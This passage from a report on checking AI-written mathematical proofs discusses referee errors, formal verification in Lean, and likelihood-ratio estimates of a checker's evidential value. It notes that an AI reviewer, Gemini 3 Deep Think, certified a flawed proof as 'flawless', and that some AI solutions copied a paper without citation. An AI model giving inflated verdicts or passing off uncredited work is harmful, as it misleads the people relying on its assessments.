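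The three specialists who approved the proof read it quickly, so they could all miss a gap in the same difficult passage. Their approvals would have been strong evidence if each had checked every step. An AI reviewer, Gemini 3 Deep Think, also missed the gap. It had marked the proof as correct before any expert saw it, though its instructions reserved that verdict for solutions that were "flawless" and "completely rigorous".

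Five of seven experts judged the other version's proof of problem 8 correct. Feng and colleagues found that all seven essentially agreed about the mathematics. None thought the argument contained an error, and most thought parts of it were vague. They disagreed about whether such a proof was publishable after minor revisions. A five-to-two vote can therefore reflect different standards for how much detail a proof needs, without anyone having overlooked anything.

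The team also changed two verdicts from incorrect to correct. It had guessed that a solution to problem 7 was wrong, partly because it had too little expertise to check the solution before the deadline. It had recorded a solution to problem 10 as incorrect because of a misunderstanding with one expert.

### What a proof checker verifies

A proof checker such as Lean can find gaps that tired or hurried readers miss. A person or an AI system first writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, in which every expression has exactly one meaning. The checker then tests whether each step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the axioms (basic assumptions) and theorems it has already checked.

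Checking the First Proof solutions in Lean would have caught several of their errors. Lean would reject a proof that applied a theorem about almost every point to every point, or that justified a step only by "standard arguments". An author who cited a theorem that didn't exist would have to prove it or state it as an assumption, and Lean can list the assumptions behind any proof.

But Lean can only check the statement it is given. People still have to make sure that the formal statement, including all its definitions, means what they intended.

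For decades, mathematicians had tried to settle the invariant subspace problem, which is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a nontrivial closed invariant subspace. A Hilbert space is a kind of space in which lengths and angles are defined, and a bounded linear operator is a well-behaved way of transforming it. An invariant subspace is a part of the space that the operator maps into itself. "Nontrivial" rules out the whole space and the part that contains only zero. In December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, which proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version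 passed computer proof checkers.

If somebody had left "infinite-dimensional" out of the formal statement, any operator on a one-dimensional space would be a counterexample, because such a space has no subspaces except itself and zero. Lean would accept a very short proof of this, which would be correct but would establish only a trivial fact. To rule out such a mistake, a mathematician has to read the statement and its definitions, which is usually far less work than checking the whole argument.

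AI systems sometimes answer the wrong question. In the second batch of First Proof, Momus invented a wrong definition of the property it had to prove, and the UCLA system proved a weaker theorem than the geometry problem asked for. In the first batch, one version of Aletheia used an outdated meaning of a technical term. A checker would have passed these solutions if somebody had formalised them with the same wrong definitions or statements and the steps were otherwise valid.

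### How much more a checker's verdict is worth

We can compare a judge's approval with a checker's using the likelihood ratio from earlier in this report, (1 − H)/(1 − F). If the competition judges missed 8% of flawed proofs and raised no false alarms, their ratio is about 0.08, and a judge's approval would lower a 30% chance that a proof is flawed to about 3.5%.

For formal checking, we can count a proof as passed if somebody has produced a formal version that the checker accepts. Many sound proofs would not pass. Barkallah and colleagues point out that the existing libraries of formal mathematics are far from complete, and that formalising research can take months or years of expert work even with AI help. Suppose that only one sound proof in ten gets through, and one flawed proof in 10,000 gets through because of a wrong formal statement or a fault in the software. The ratio is then

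0.0001/0.1 = 0.001

and a pass lowers the 30% chance of a flaw to about 0.04%. The lack of a formal version would be almost no evidence against a proof, since 90% of sound proofs wouldn't have one either.

This advantage depends on somebody reading the formal statement carefully. If one flawed proof in 100 passed because its formal statement was wrong, the ratio would be 0.1, and a pass would be slightly weaker evidence than a competition judge's approval. The risk is small for the invariant subspace problem, because the question is short and many mathematicians know exactly what it means. It is larger for a theorem that depends on dozens of specialised definitions, since a mistake in any of them could change the theorem's meaning.

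Referees also notice defects that a checker doesn't test for. Two of the passing solutions to a First Proof problem about Möbius bands closely followed a paper by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. They even used the paper's labels, but didn't cite it. The mathematics was correct, so a checker would have accepted it, but a journal might have rejected the solutions for plagiarism.

Formal checking could also help measure how well referees catch errors. A tester could take proofs that have passed a checker, write them out in ordinary mathematical language, and replace one lemma in half of them with a false one. The checker could confirm a counterexample to each false lemma, so no referee's opinion would be needed to establish that it was false. Specialists who didn't know which proofs had been altered would referee them all, some working quickly and others taking several days per proof.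 Their hit and false-alarm rates would show how much more reliable a careful referee's approval is than a hurried one's.
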